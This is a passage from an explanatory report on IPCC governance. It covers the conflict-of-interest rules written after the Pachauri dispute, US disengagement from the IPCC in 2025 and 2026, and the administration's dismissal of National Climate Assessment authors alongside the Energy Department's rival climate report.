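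The accounting firm KPMG examined Pachauri's finances and found no evidence that he had gained personally from his advisory roles. The fees had gone to TERI. The inquiry was not fully independent, because TERI had hired KPMG, but nobody has substantiated the claim that he enriched himself. The Sunday Telegraph, which had published the best-known version of the charges, apologised in August 2010. Shapiro's group made no finding about Pachauri.

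The remaining, narrower question was whether a chair can be impartial when companies with a stake in the subject pay the institute he runs. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy with which to answer it, so newspapers, bloggers and an accountant chosen by one side took up the dispute.

### How the conflict-of-interest policy works

The task group that drafted the policy looked at rules that other international organisations apply to salaried staff. In its proposal to the IPCC (2011), it rejected them as unsuitable for volunteers and likely to deter scientists. Jim Skea, now the IPCC's chair, was rapporteur for the negotiations in Abu Dhabi, where delegates argued over whether to set a financial threshold and whose finances to include besides the expert's own. A British delegate called it ironic that people in the room were negotiating rules that might apply to them.

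The current conflict of interest policy (IPCC, 2024) covers Bureau members, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of technical support units, but not contributing authors, who supply text or data to a chapter. It defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give "any person or organization" an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count as conflicts of interest; the IPCC calls them bias and tries to manage them by balancing each team.

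A later paragraph defines the term more narrowly, as a case where "an individual could secure a direct and material gain". Because the money went to Pachauri's institute, officials could have found a conflict under the first definition and dismissed it under the second.

Everyone covered by the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy fills in a form before starting work and reports changes each year. The form asks about jobs, consulting, research money, investments, patents, expert testimony, board memberships and who pays for travel. A conflict-of-interest committee, made up of the executive committee's elected members and two legal experts from the IPCC's parent agencies, reviews candidates for the Bureau. Candidates with a conflict that cannot be resolved are barred from election. The Bureau members of each working group decide on conflicts among its authors and review editors.

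Reviewers first discuss with the person how to remove the conflict, for example by selling shares or staying out of certain decisions. Authors can appeal to the committee, and people whose cases the committee decided can appeal to the full Bureau. In exceptional cases, an author with an unresolved conflict may stay if nobody else could make the same contribution, but the committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons. All other forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

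The IPCC's leaders therefore judge each other, although nobody may take part in their own case. The original procedures provided a partial check, a group of three outside advisers (IPCC, 2011). In 2016 a subcommittee recommended abolishing the group because it cost 15,000 Swiss francs a year and had no contentious cases to consider (IPCC, 2016). The current policy no longer mentions it. The saving was tiny, and the lack of contentious cases was a weak reason to remove the advisers, since they would have mattered most when one arose.

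A secretariat paper for the IPCC (2016) describes the first years of the conflict-of-interest policy. The committee reviewed 45 forms in March 2013 and found no conflicts. It also cleared the candidates in the 2015 elections, who had sent in 87 forms, after looking into a few cases. Many candidates had answered "No" to all three questions, which gave the committee little information, so it sometimes had to check their CVs. The secretariat saw repeated complaints as a sign of "uneasiness with the system". Governments then approved a longer form that asks about many more kinds of interest.

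The committee worried most about cases involving governments rather than companies. Some Bureau members also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations, so they had a professional interest in how the IPCC described the issues they were negotiating. In 2014 the committee decided that one co-chair had no conflict of interest, but advised her not to negotiate on subjects she handled for the IPCC. It had already recommended that senior leaders sit apart from their national delegations when governments approve reports.

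In Abu Dhabi, governments removed a line requiring people to disclose that they belonged to a government delegation, because many countries have few experts and need the same people for delegations and assessments. The disclosure form later restored much of this requirement and now covers posts in government agencies and links with the UN climate convention. This information is useful to the IPCC, but the forms are secret, so a scientist accused in the press cannot point to a public record, and outsiders have to trust that the scientist's colleagues reviewed the form carefully.

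### Whether the reforms helped

The evidence on how the IPCC has handled later errors is encouraging but limited. *UN panel issues corrections for climate report* (2013) describes six corrections to the summary of Working Group I's volume for the fifth assessment, mostly small changes to estimates of past emissions. The IPCC announced them less than two months after releasing the summary, whereas it had taken almost three years to admit the glacier error. No mistake in the fifth or sixth assessment has caused a scandal as large as the one over the glacier error.

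But the authors had found the 2013 errors themselves, so the case does not show how well the protocol handles a complaint that authors resist. There may have been no scandal partly because authors remembered the last one, or because journalists had lost interest. A better test would check random samples of statements from the 2007 volumes and their successors against the original sources. It would have to include Working Group II, which relies more on unpublished material than Working Group I does and made the worst mistakes in 2007.

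Some critics doubted the IPCC's openness from the start. Pielke (2010) called for a simple list of the IPCC's answers to each recommendation, and complained that Chris Field, a co-chair of Working Group II, had assured authors that the Busan decisions were good without explaining what they were. The complaint was fair at the time, but seven months later the decisions from Abu Dhabi quoted the recommendations on procedures one by one, with governments' answers to each.

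A more lasting criticism is that governments rejected the ideas that would have limited insiders' control. Shapiro's group had written that its proposals would fundamentally reform the IPCC's management if governments adopted them "in their entirety", which they did not. Shapiro still said he was gratified that governments had found the main recommendations useful. Both the criticism and his satisfaction are reasonable, because the reforms dealt much better with careless sourcing and slow corrections than with doubts about who supervises the leaders. Bureau members' complaints in 2026 about unclear and uneven treatment of declared interests suggest that those doubts have lasted. *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2026) reported that governments put off the wider review of the rules that March.

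In his preface to the review, Shapiro predicted that climate science and policy would remain controversial because so many interests were at stake, including those of different nations, industries and future generations. Clearer rules can remove a real error from the argument, or at least get it corrected sooner, but they do not give a government a reason to accept an accurate finding it dislikes. The 2014 dispute over emissions by income group and the dispute over the current timetable both came after the reforms, and neither began with a mistake that an error protocol could correct.

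## Withdrawing scientists and membership: the United States and the IPCC in 2025 and 2026

IPCC members do not have to attend plenaries, nominate authors or contribute money, so a government can stop taking part in an assessment and the other members cannot prevent it. The United States stopped taking part in February 2025, eleven months before President Donald Trump ordered a formal withdrawal. It had been the IPCC's largest donor and had attended every plenary since 1988.

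### Hangzhou, February 2025

On 4 February 2025, about two weeks after returning to office, Trump ordered a review of US membership in international organisations. Federal agencies cut off the IPCC before the review was finished. The administration kept the US delegation away from the plenary that opened in Hangzhou on 24 February, according to an unnamed government official quoted in Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*. *How Trump Could Be Derailing Major Global Climate Report*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, excerpts a Washington Post report in which three unnamed officials said the ban covered both scientists and diplomats. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in the week after the meeting that he had received no formal communication from the United States.

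Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of Working Group III, on mitigation, was one of the absent scientists. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Creates Uncertainty for World's Crucial Climate Report* (2025) reported that NASA confirmed on the opening day that she was not attending and refused a request to interview her. Some news reports described a general stop-work order for federal scientists, but Gavin Schmidt, director of a NASA climate institute, wrote that there was "no blanket prohibition" on US scientists working with the IPCC. The order was therefore probably narrower than those reports suggested.

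NASA also ended its contract for Working Group III's technical support unit. The Biden administration had committed about $1.5 million to the unit, according to *NASA cuts off international climate science support* (2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* noted that nine of the unit's ten staff were American. They kept their jobs but could not work for the IPCC from 14 February. A NASA spokesperson told Nature that the agency was following guidance "to eliminate non-essential consulting contracts". Saving money may explain why NASA ended the contract, but not why the State Department's diplomats did not travel that same week.

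Skea could not remember a comparable case. Working Group III had lost its American support staff less than two years into the cycle, but its support unit also had an office in Malaysia, the home of the other co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira. Norway, New Zealand and the United States had helped to pay for that office. Scientific American expected the loss to delay the group's work. No delay had appeared by the end of 2025. The IPCC announced its authors in August, and all three working groups held their first author meeting in December, as planned. These dates reveal little about how much extra work fell on the people who remained.

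Calvin lost her NASA job soon afterwards. On 10 March 2025 NASA announced that it had eliminated the chief scientist's office, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NASA Eliminates Office of the Chief Scientist, Other Departments* (2025). She remained co-chair because governments had elected her for the whole assessment cycle and NASA could not end her term. That summer Skea said he saw no prospect of her leaving the role, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. She now helps lead a group of 222 scientists. When the United States dropped its support for Robert Watson in 2002, his term was ending and other governments could replace him, but in 2025 the next election was years away.

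### A substitute for the State Department

The next step after Hangzhou was choosing authors. American scientists had normally applied to the State Department, which ran the process with the US Global Change Research Program, the office that coordinates federal climate research. PI-CASC's *Open Call for Author Nominations* (2024), a notice from a climate research centre in Hawaii, shows that the two were still seeking authors in September 2024, for the special report on cities. The United States nominated about 250 people for that report but nobody for the three main volumes.

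A group of universities did so instead. They began building a web portal for applicants in late February and early March, before they knew whether the government would act. Their effort became the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* lists ten founding members, from Princeton, Yale and Rutgers to small colleges such as Dickinson and the College of the Atlantic. Pamela McElwee, a professor of human ecology at Rutgers, chairs the alliance.

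Observer organisations, like governments, may nominate IPCC authors, and all the alliance's members were already observers, so it needed no new rule. Scientists could put their own names forward through the portal, as AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) explained, and the universities then submitted nominations to the IPCC. The alliance had only weeks to find candidates, because nominations opened in early March and closed in mid-April. It nominated 282 people, or 284 by another count on its website. In December 2025 it nominated another 33 for a report on how countries should count carbon dioxide removal in their emission inventories.

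Authors are unpaid but have to travel to meetings several times during a cycle, and the State Department used to pay for Americans' travel. The alliance and AGU have raised money to replace that funding. Chris Field, who co-chaired Working Group II for the fifth assessment, told Carbon Brief that several philanthropies had also provided funding. Skea said such money had allowed Americans writing the cities report to attend meetings in person instead of only online. No published account yet shows whether the donations will last until the cycle ends in 2029.

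The alliance depends on the plenary, which decides which organisations become observers. In Bangkok in March 2026, the plenary admitted 20 more, including the California Institute of Technology. Four older applications were still pending, and Saudi Arabia wanted to dismiss them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Universities that are already observers can still nominate people regardless of what happens to those applications. In a country without observer universities, scientists whose government refused to nominate them would have to rely on another country, a foreign organisation or the IPCC's own leaders.

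### How many authors the United States lost

In August 2025 the IPCC (2025) announced that it had chosen 664 authors and review editors for the three main volumes from 3,771 nominees. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted 55 at US institutions. The previous cycle had 74 US-based participants out of 721. The US number fell by about a quarter, and the US share fell from 10.3% to 8.3%. Other published totals differ because they include different people.

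*The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) reported that the IPCC had approved 63 US scientists. The IPCC therefore approved at most 22% of the alliance's nominees, compared with about 18% of nominees from all countries. The 22% assumes that the alliance nominated all 63, but some may have had other sponsors.

| Source | US total | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Tandon | 55 | Authors and review editors working at US institutions |
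| Inside Climate News | 46 | American researchers, probably counted by citizenship |
| Harvey and Schonhardt | 63 | US scientists approved as authors, with no further definition |
| AGU | More than 70 | US citizens and US-based experts in all IPCC roles, including committees |

Tandon's count is the best for comparing the two cycles because it classifies authors by place of work in both. It does not support McElwee's statement to Inside Climate News that there were as many US scientists as in the previous cycle.

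McElwee also said that the loss of federal support was not the only reason for the decline, and the figures support her. The IPCC chose fewer authors overall and raised the share from developing countries and economies in transition from 44% to 51%. Among authors from developed countries, the US share fell only from about 18% to about 17%. This comparison is rough because the IPCC's percentages seem to be based on citizenship, while Tandon's figures are based on workplace. A shortage of American candidates may also have helped the IPCC choose more people from elsewhere. Still, a good part of the decline would probably have happened even under a friendlier administration. McElwee was not worried about the decline, because "it's made space for other folks".

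The loss of federal scientists among the American authors is more serious. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the previous cycle and has one in this cycle, listed with a retirement date of 30 April 2025. McElwee told Harvey and Schonhardt that the number of federal scientists willing to be nominated "dropped precipitously", because they felt they could not take on the role. An alliance of universities cannot protect a government employee who volunteers. IPCC authors can still cite the agency's data and papers, but most of the people who maintain some of the world's main climate records will not be there to explain the records' weaknesses.

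### Leaving a body that is not a treaty

Trump signed a memorandum on 7 January 2026 directing federal agencies to leave 66 organisations, including the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the 1992 UN climate convention. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), states that belonging to these bodies, taking part in them or supporting them is contrary to US interests.

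A country leaves the climate convention by notifying the UN secretary-general in writing, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. American lawyers disagree about whether a president can do this without the Senate, and whether a later president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin. The IPCC has no such procedure, because any member of the UN or the WMO may take part and there is no membership document to cancel. According to Carbon Brief, a country can disengage by missing plenaries, nominating no authors and giving no money.

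The memorandum defines withdrawal similarly, but only for UN bodies, for which "withdrawal means ceasing participation in or funding to those entities" as far as the law permits. It lists the IPCC among 35 non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded the IPCC and it calls itself a UN body. Read literally, the definition does not cover the IPCC. This makes no practical difference, because stopping participation and funding is the only kind of withdrawal available.

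Neither of those agencies, the WMO and the UN Environment Programme, is on the list. As long as the United States belongs to the UN or the WMO, it keeps the right to attend IPCC plenaries. The IPCC said the next day that participation was open to all members of either organisation "with or without a formal announcement". Trump or a future president could send a delegation back without asking the Senate or the IPCC.

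### The administration's reasons

The memorandum gives no separate reason for leaving the IPCC. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), says all 66 bodies no longer serve American interests. It says many of them promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", as quoted in CounterVortex's *Trump orders withdrawal from UN climate process*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had led the review, called the institutions "redundant in their scope", according to Net Zero Investor's *UN climate chief warns US withdrawal from IPCC, UNFCCC*. The administration also called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful".

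These charges cannot all apply to every organization on a list that also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. "Redundant" is a weak charge against the IPCC, since no other body produces a climate assessment that governments approve line by line. The IPCC was not expensive either. The complaint about climate policies has slightly more basis, because Working Group III assesses policies and the 2010 review had warned IPCC leaders against seeming to advocate them. But the IPCC's mandate is to assess options without recommending any, and the administration cited no passage that recommended one. Trump has called climate change a hoax, which explains the withdrawal more simply than anything in the official documents.

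The IPCC's reply contained no criticism. Skea stated that the panel's attention "remains firmly on the delivery of these reports". This restraint suits a body that wants the United States to return and whose other members include governments with complaints of their own. Scientific societies spoke more freely. AGU (2026) called the withdrawals "a grievous setback", and the alliance found the decision "disappointing but not surprising", since it had formed partly to prepare for a withdrawal. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former IPCC vice-chair, said it was "simply nonsensical" to claim that the IPCC's work was against US interests, noting that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had helped create the panel.

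Some of the alarm over the January 2026 memorandum was about losses that had already happened. The United States had missed both 2025 plenaries, in Hangzhou and Lima, and had given the IPCC no money that year. An early legal commentary, Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), found the memorandum's symbolic effect obvious but, because of these earlier losses, its practical effect harder to measure. The memorandum did make it harder for a sympathetic official to quietly renew a contract or approve a trip.

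### Money

The United States has given the IPCC about $67 million since 1988, around 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct donor, the European Union. In 2024 it gave about $1.8 million, while Germany, the second-largest donor that year, gave $383,000. The 2024 US contribution would cover a fifth of the IPCC's annual budget, which is about $9 million according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*.

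When the first Trump administration cut its contribution in 2017, several other governments gave more to make up for it, and the United States later resumed paying. Divided equally among the 34 other countries and organisations that contributed in 2024, the missing $1.8 million is about $53,000 each. That is a small sum for a rich government, and a few of them could have covered the whole gap. But in Lima in October 2025, the IPCC reported an "accelerating decline" in annual contributions and could only invite members to give more "if possible". The value of its trust fund has fallen by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because of the United States and partly because support from other countries has been uneven.

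Skea said in 2026 that the IPCC should have enough money to finish the reports planned through 2029, except in some "worst-case" scenarios, and that he had no "existential angst" about it. The secretariat was more pessimistic, warning in Bangkok that cash could run out by the end of 2028. The loss of US money left the IPCC with much less in reserve when governments failed to agree on a budget that October.

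### The missing delegation

The alliance can supply authors and pay for their flights, but it cannot sit in the plenary as a government. Observer organisations have no vote (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, *Alliance of US-based IPCC observer organizations, hosted by AGU, opens application portal*, 2025). They cannot elect the Bureau, approve a budget or object to a sentence in a summary for policymakers. American authors will still attend approval sessions to advise on whether changes fit their chapters, but they will not represent the United States.

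The US delegation used to include officials from the State Department and other agencies, who reviewed the summaries and then negotiated them line by line. McElwee argued that staying away was "not serving the U.S. interest", because the negotiation makes a summary useful to policymakers. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers and a former IPCC lead author, was less sure. He thought an administration that would not negotiate about climate change anyway would lose little by staying away, "so maybe it doesn't matter much".

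The IPCC loses more from the US withdrawal than the United States does. Bert Bolin, its first chair, wanted scientists and governments to agree on a summary together so that no government could later say "I didn't know or I disagree", according to an interview in Living on Earth's *US Leaves Top Climate Science Body*. A US government that did not take part in approving the next summaries can say both, and later administrations could too, because no American official will have accepted the text.

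### Absence compared with obstruction

The United States missed the Hangzhou meeting, while several other governments attended and objected, so the effects of absence and objection can be compared directly. Skea told Carbon Brief that the American absence "didn't disturb the basic way that the meeting operated". He added that about 60 members miss every meeting and that nobody had mentioned the United States. At Hangzhou, 71 of the 195 members were absent. Delegates still agreed on the outlines of all three volumes.

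The governments that attended had more effect on the outcome, since only they could block proposals. Some experts had proposed that the reports include plain-language summaries for local authorities, companies and the public. About 20 countries, including the United Kingdom, Chile and China, supported a milder version, in which authors would provide an overview of each chapter. Delegates deleted the idea after Algeria, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it.

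The United States also did not cause the deadlock over the reports' dates. Governments had already failed twice to agree in 2024, when the United States was still attending, and the later failures came from disputes among those who remained. So far, obstruction by participating governments has done the IPCC more visible harm than the American absence.

Staying in the IPCC also has advantages for a government that wants more influence over an assessment, and the United States gave them up. Saudi Arabia objects often but still takes part in everything, including the selection of authors. Tandon found that 13 authors work at Saudi institutions, though only five of them are Saudi citizens. The King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center alone has five authors, as many as the whole University of California. Nominating experts is a normal part of membership, and these authors may be excellent.

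Whether a government's absence weakens the body depends on what that government would have done there. Many of the delegations that left Hangzhou early came from small island states and poor countries, so the final decisions were made without some of the strongest supporters of faster reports. The Trump administration would probably have used its seat differently. When it briefly joined the talks on the Global Environment Outlook in October 2025, it rejected most of the report.

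Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Carbon Brief that the US absence from the UN climate negotiations would probably lead to better results, because Trump's officials "would have only messed things up". He accepted that, over time, slower countries could use the absence as an excuse. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, expected the opposite, because American diplomats had often acted as brokers and agreement might be harder without them. Both points apply to the IPCC, which also decides by consensus. The US absence helps the IPCC by removing this administration's objections, but it also removes the experienced delegation that earlier administrations sent. The IPCC cannot have such a delegation back without risking those objections, because each member government chooses its own delegates.

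The damage from absence also builds up more slowly. A blocked decision is obvious by the end of the week, but the effects of losing a donor and federal scientists may not be clear until the reports appear. Absence can also make obstruction worse. With large reserves, the IPCC could survive a long budget dispute, but without its main donor, a delay would threaten its work sooner.

A government that leaves one body may still try to influence others. In 2025 the administration threatened countries and negotiators with tariffs and the loss of visa rights if they supported a plan at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to cut emissions from ships. Members then delayed the plan. The United States has stayed in that agency, probably because shipping rules can cost American companies money, while the IPCC's findings bind nobody. If it decided that the summary of the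 IPCC's report on cities mattered, it could still send delegates to Singapore in March, object to particular sentences, and stay away again afterwards.

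## Dismissing authors and commissioning a rival report: US climate assessments in 2025

The US government had far more power over its own National Climate Assessment, a federal report on how climate change affects the country, than over the IPCC, whose work would continue even if the United States left. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed everyone working on the next edition of the assessment. Three months later the Energy Department published a report by five researchers who dispute much of mainstream climate science.

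### The dismissals of April 2025

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the federal government to send the president and Congress an assessment at least every four years. The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) produces the assessment, which must discuss scientific uncertainties, analyse effects on subjects from farming to human health, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years. The act's wording on these requirements, reproduced in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026), does not specify who should write the assessment. Large teams of federal staff, academics and people from business wrote the first five editions, with several rounds of public comment.

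In early April 2025 NASA cancelled its contract with ICF International, a consulting firm that helped coordinate the National Climate Assessment, as Eos' *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025) reported. On 28 April an email released the sixth edition's authors from their roles. Hersher (2025), in *White House dismisses authors of major climate report*, put their number at about 400. The only reason given in the email, which was published in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Authors for Forthcoming Sixth National Climate Assessment Disbanded by Trump Administration*, was that officials were re-evaluating the assessment's scope "in accordance with" the 1990 Act. But the Act already lists the subjects the assessment must cover, and officials could have reviewed its scope without dismissing every author.

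The dismissals did not in themselves break the four-year rule. The fifth edition came out in 2023, and the team had been preparing to publish the sixth in 2027, according to CBS News' *Trump administration dismisses nearly 400 scientists*. In 2018, during Trump's first term, officials considered withholding the finished fourth assessment, according to Scientific American, but the government released it. By dismissing the team before the sixth was finished, the administration avoided having to decide again whether to withhold a completed report.

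On 2 May AGU (2025) and the American Meteorological Society (AMS) offered the authors another place to publish by inviting papers for a joint collection across more than 29 journals. Papers go through normal peer review, and authors who cannot afford the fees can ask for a waiver or reduction. AGU and AMS's *U.S. Climate Collection* describes the collection as "not itself an assessment". The first paper appeared on 22 September 2026, almost 17 months after the announcement. AMS Headlines' *First Paper Published in the U.S. Climate Collection* (2026) reports that the paper's 175 authors outline research priorities for future assessments. The collection may preserve much of the research, but it does not yet give a city engineer one agreed estimate of future flooding.

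### Five authors and a weekend of review

Energy Secretary Chris Wright himself chose five people to write the rival report: the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. Two had been involved in earlier disputes over the IPCC. In its 2001 fax, ExxonMobil had proposed Christy as science lead for the US delegation, and McKitrick had co-written one of the papers that Phil Jones wanted to keep out of the 2007 report.

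The Department of Energy (2025) released the 141-page *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* on 29 July and presented it as a critical look at "the conventional narrative on climate change". Its authors wrote it in about four months. The Japan Times (2025) noted that comprehensive assessments usually take hundreds of experts several years.

The internal review was even quicker. On Saturday 19 July, Travis Fisher, the department adviser who organised the project, emailed the authors that he had sent the text to eight reviewers, five from the national laboratories and three from the department's Office of Science, and had asked them to finish by the end of Monday (Fisher, 2025, *Review of CWG Report*). The IPCC normally gives expert reviewers eight weeks for a draft. *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show* (Waldman, 2026) reports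 that one reviewer replied that many of the topics needed more time, and another admitted to lacking the laboratory scientists' technical depth. The department nevertheless advertised the review as internal peer review.

The comments that did arrive were often harsh. One reviewer called the authors' criticism of climate models "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". Another thought it misleading to say that sea-level rise at US tide gauges was not accelerating overall. Fisher told the authors he had a "hunch that most comments will be rejected", but McKitrick told Waldman (2026), in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, that the authors went through every comment carefully and revised the draft. It is unclear how much they changed. The review also came late, because the group had already sent a version to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May, according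 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

### Carbon dioxide and crops

The five authors accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet. According to the Department of Energy's summary, they concluded that this warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good, and that US policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, that more carbon dioxide in the air directly enhances plant growth and so increases agricultural productivity.

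This claim is based on a real effect, since plants make sugars from carbon dioxide and some crops grow faster when the air contains more of it. The report cited research by Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, who agreed that it described this result correctly. But she told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*) that it had ignored another result, which is that crops grown this way contain more carbohydrate and less of most other nutrients. In experiments with twice the carbon dioxide, the protein content of wheat and rice fell by about 10%, B vitamins by about 30% and micronutrients by about 5%. Wheat and rice supply almost half of the calories that people eat worldwide.

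Bigger harvests could make up for some of this. If each kilogram of grain has 10% less protein, a field that yields about 11% more grain produces the same amount of protein. For B vitamins, the harvest would have to grow by about 43%. But a family that eats the same amount of rice still gets less protein and fewer vitamins. The report's statement about growth can therefore be true and still mislead readers about nutrition. One of the department's own reviewers had objected that it was "misleading" to mention faster growth without the drawbacks. Ebi's figures are also limited, because they do not include the effects of heat and drought on the size of the harvest.

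### The scientific replies

Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers organised the longest reply. More than 85 scientists wrote about 450 pages, roughly three for every page they were criticising, according to *Climate Experts' Review U.S. DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Kaplan, 2025). Kopp said in The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025) that they did it in less than a month because the department had organised no outside peer review. The volunteers went through the text point by point and filed their review during the department's 30-day comment period. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) concludes in its summary that the five authors failed to represent evidence of danger that had grown stronger since 2009.

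The volunteers were not neutral. They organised themselves, and Kopp had said that the department's authors misrepresented his research. But their independence matters less because readers can compare each objection with the text and the studies it cites. Koonin told The Japan Times that the review looked like "exactly the kind of discussion" he had hoped to start, and Curry also welcomed it.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, submitted a 135-page assessment to the EPA. They concluded that the science linking emissions to public harm had strengthened since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. Their conclusion carries more institutional weight than the volunteers' review, but the volunteers give more detail on where the five authors went wrong. Another 114 public health researchers sent the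 EPA their own rebuttal.

### The court case and the EPA's decision

On 12 August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued over how Wright had set up the group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires agencies that take advice from organised groups of outsiders to do so openly and to balance the membership. The plaintiffs alleged that the department had hidden the group for months and picked all five members for their scepticism.

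That September, Judge William Young ruled that the Act applied to the group but refused to block its work immediately, partly because the plaintiffs had already commented on its findings and could challenge any rule based on them. By January 2026 the department had conceded the violations, according to a brief by the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2026). Young then ordered the department to release disputed emails, including the names of the internal reviewers. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists his judgment of 30 January 2026 as the latest ruling. He declared that the group had been subject to the Act, held that releasing the records had remedied the harm done by secrecy, and dismissed the EPA as a defendant. He did not grant the plaintiffs' request to stop both agencies from relying on the report, and he did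 not rule on the report's science.

The EPA wanted the report to support repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and was the basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks. When the agency proposed the repeal in July 2025, it cited the five authors' work at least 16 times. In a footnote to the final repeal, on 12 February 2026, it said it "is not relying" on the report "for any aspect of this final action" because of commenters' concerns. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set emission standards in response to global climate change. *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency also deleted passages claiming that scientists exaggerate the dangers of warming.

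Dessler thought the EPA dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court". He is probably right, though a purely legal argument would have appealed to the agency anyway, since it would not have to win a scientific dispute. The critics got the report removed from the rule but could not prevent the repeal. The EPA also wrote that it could not resolve "remaining scientific controversies" in this rule, so it still treated the science as unsettled, even though the National Academies had found the evidence stronger than before.

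The EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group. An April 2025 email seems to contradict this. In it, Fisher promised the authors closer coordination with the EPA's lawyers and assured them the agency would wait for their work.

### Whether earlier assessments excluded dissent

The authors and the administration defended the report as a correction to assessments that had excluded other views. Koonin wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it was "free from political influence", unlike earlier assessments. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, complained of "consensus enforcement" in her field.

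They have some grounds for this complaint. Jones did want to exclude McKitrick's paper, and outsiders who criticise a field often get a cool reception. Critics can also be right on particular points, as when Kopp himself agreed with the administration in 2026 that scenarios with very high emissions do not describe the expected future. But Jones failed to keep the paper out, and Christy had been an IPCC lead author. The record shows hostility to some dissenters and at least one attempt to exclude a paper, but not a system that kept dissenters out.

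The remedy also did not fit the complaint that earlier teams had too few dissenters, because Wright chose five people from one side when he could have appointed a mixed group. NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026) quotes emails in which Curry told her co-authors in June 2025, about two months after the dismissals, that the assessment system was "really broken" and needed a "purge".

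Koonin's claim about political influence is weaker. Spencer said that officials did not pressure the authors over their conclusions and told them to stick to science. No published email shows officials ordering the authors to reach particular conclusions. But in April Spencer had told the group that he hoped to raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the endangerment finding into question, and Fisher sent the authors the relevant parts of the Clean Air Act and offered help with "targeting" their work. If Wright had picked people whose views he already knew, they did not need instructions about what to conclude.

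Spencer also argued that criticising a report for being useful to a government is hypocritical, because governments use IPCC reports in the same way. He is right that usefulness is not a fault, but the IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, while the public learnt what the department's reviewers had written only because of a lawsuit.

### A rival to a national body and to an international one

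Wright told the court in 2025 that he had disbanded the group. In May of that year, Fisher had predicted that officials would ask its members to help with the sixth National Climate Assessment, and suggested that their report, if put through the official process, "probably could be NCA 6". Fisher later denied that the group had been preparing the assessment. In December 2025 the administration invited its members to work on it, according to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*.

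The White House dismantled the Global Change Research Program in 2025 and revived it in July 2026 under Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who has called climate change an "imaginary problem". A spokesperson said the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science". S&P Global (2026) reported that work on the assessment was still halted.

On 25 August the programme's new leadership proposed to amend the 2023 assessment's treatment of worst-case scenarios, on the grounds that UN scientists had found one such scenario implausible, according to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026). The administration, which had left the IPCC, was thus citing UN scientists against its own government's assessment. Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, accepted the point about the scenarios but wanted the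 whole amendment withdrawn, arguing that it should be considered in a new assessment with full peer review.

None of these steps would work in the same way against the IPCC.

| Step | National Climate Assessment | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Removing authors | The administration dismissed about 400 by email | A government can withhold support from its own scientists but cannot dismiss authors |
| Choosing replacements | The administration invited the five authors of the rival report | Working group leaders choose from nominees put forward by many governments and observer organisations |
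| Changing a published report | The programme proposed an amendment and invited comments | Authors and Bureau members handle alleged errors, and changes to a summary need governments' approval |
| Using a rival report | It could become the basis of the next official edition | Authors can weigh it as one source among thousands and reject it |

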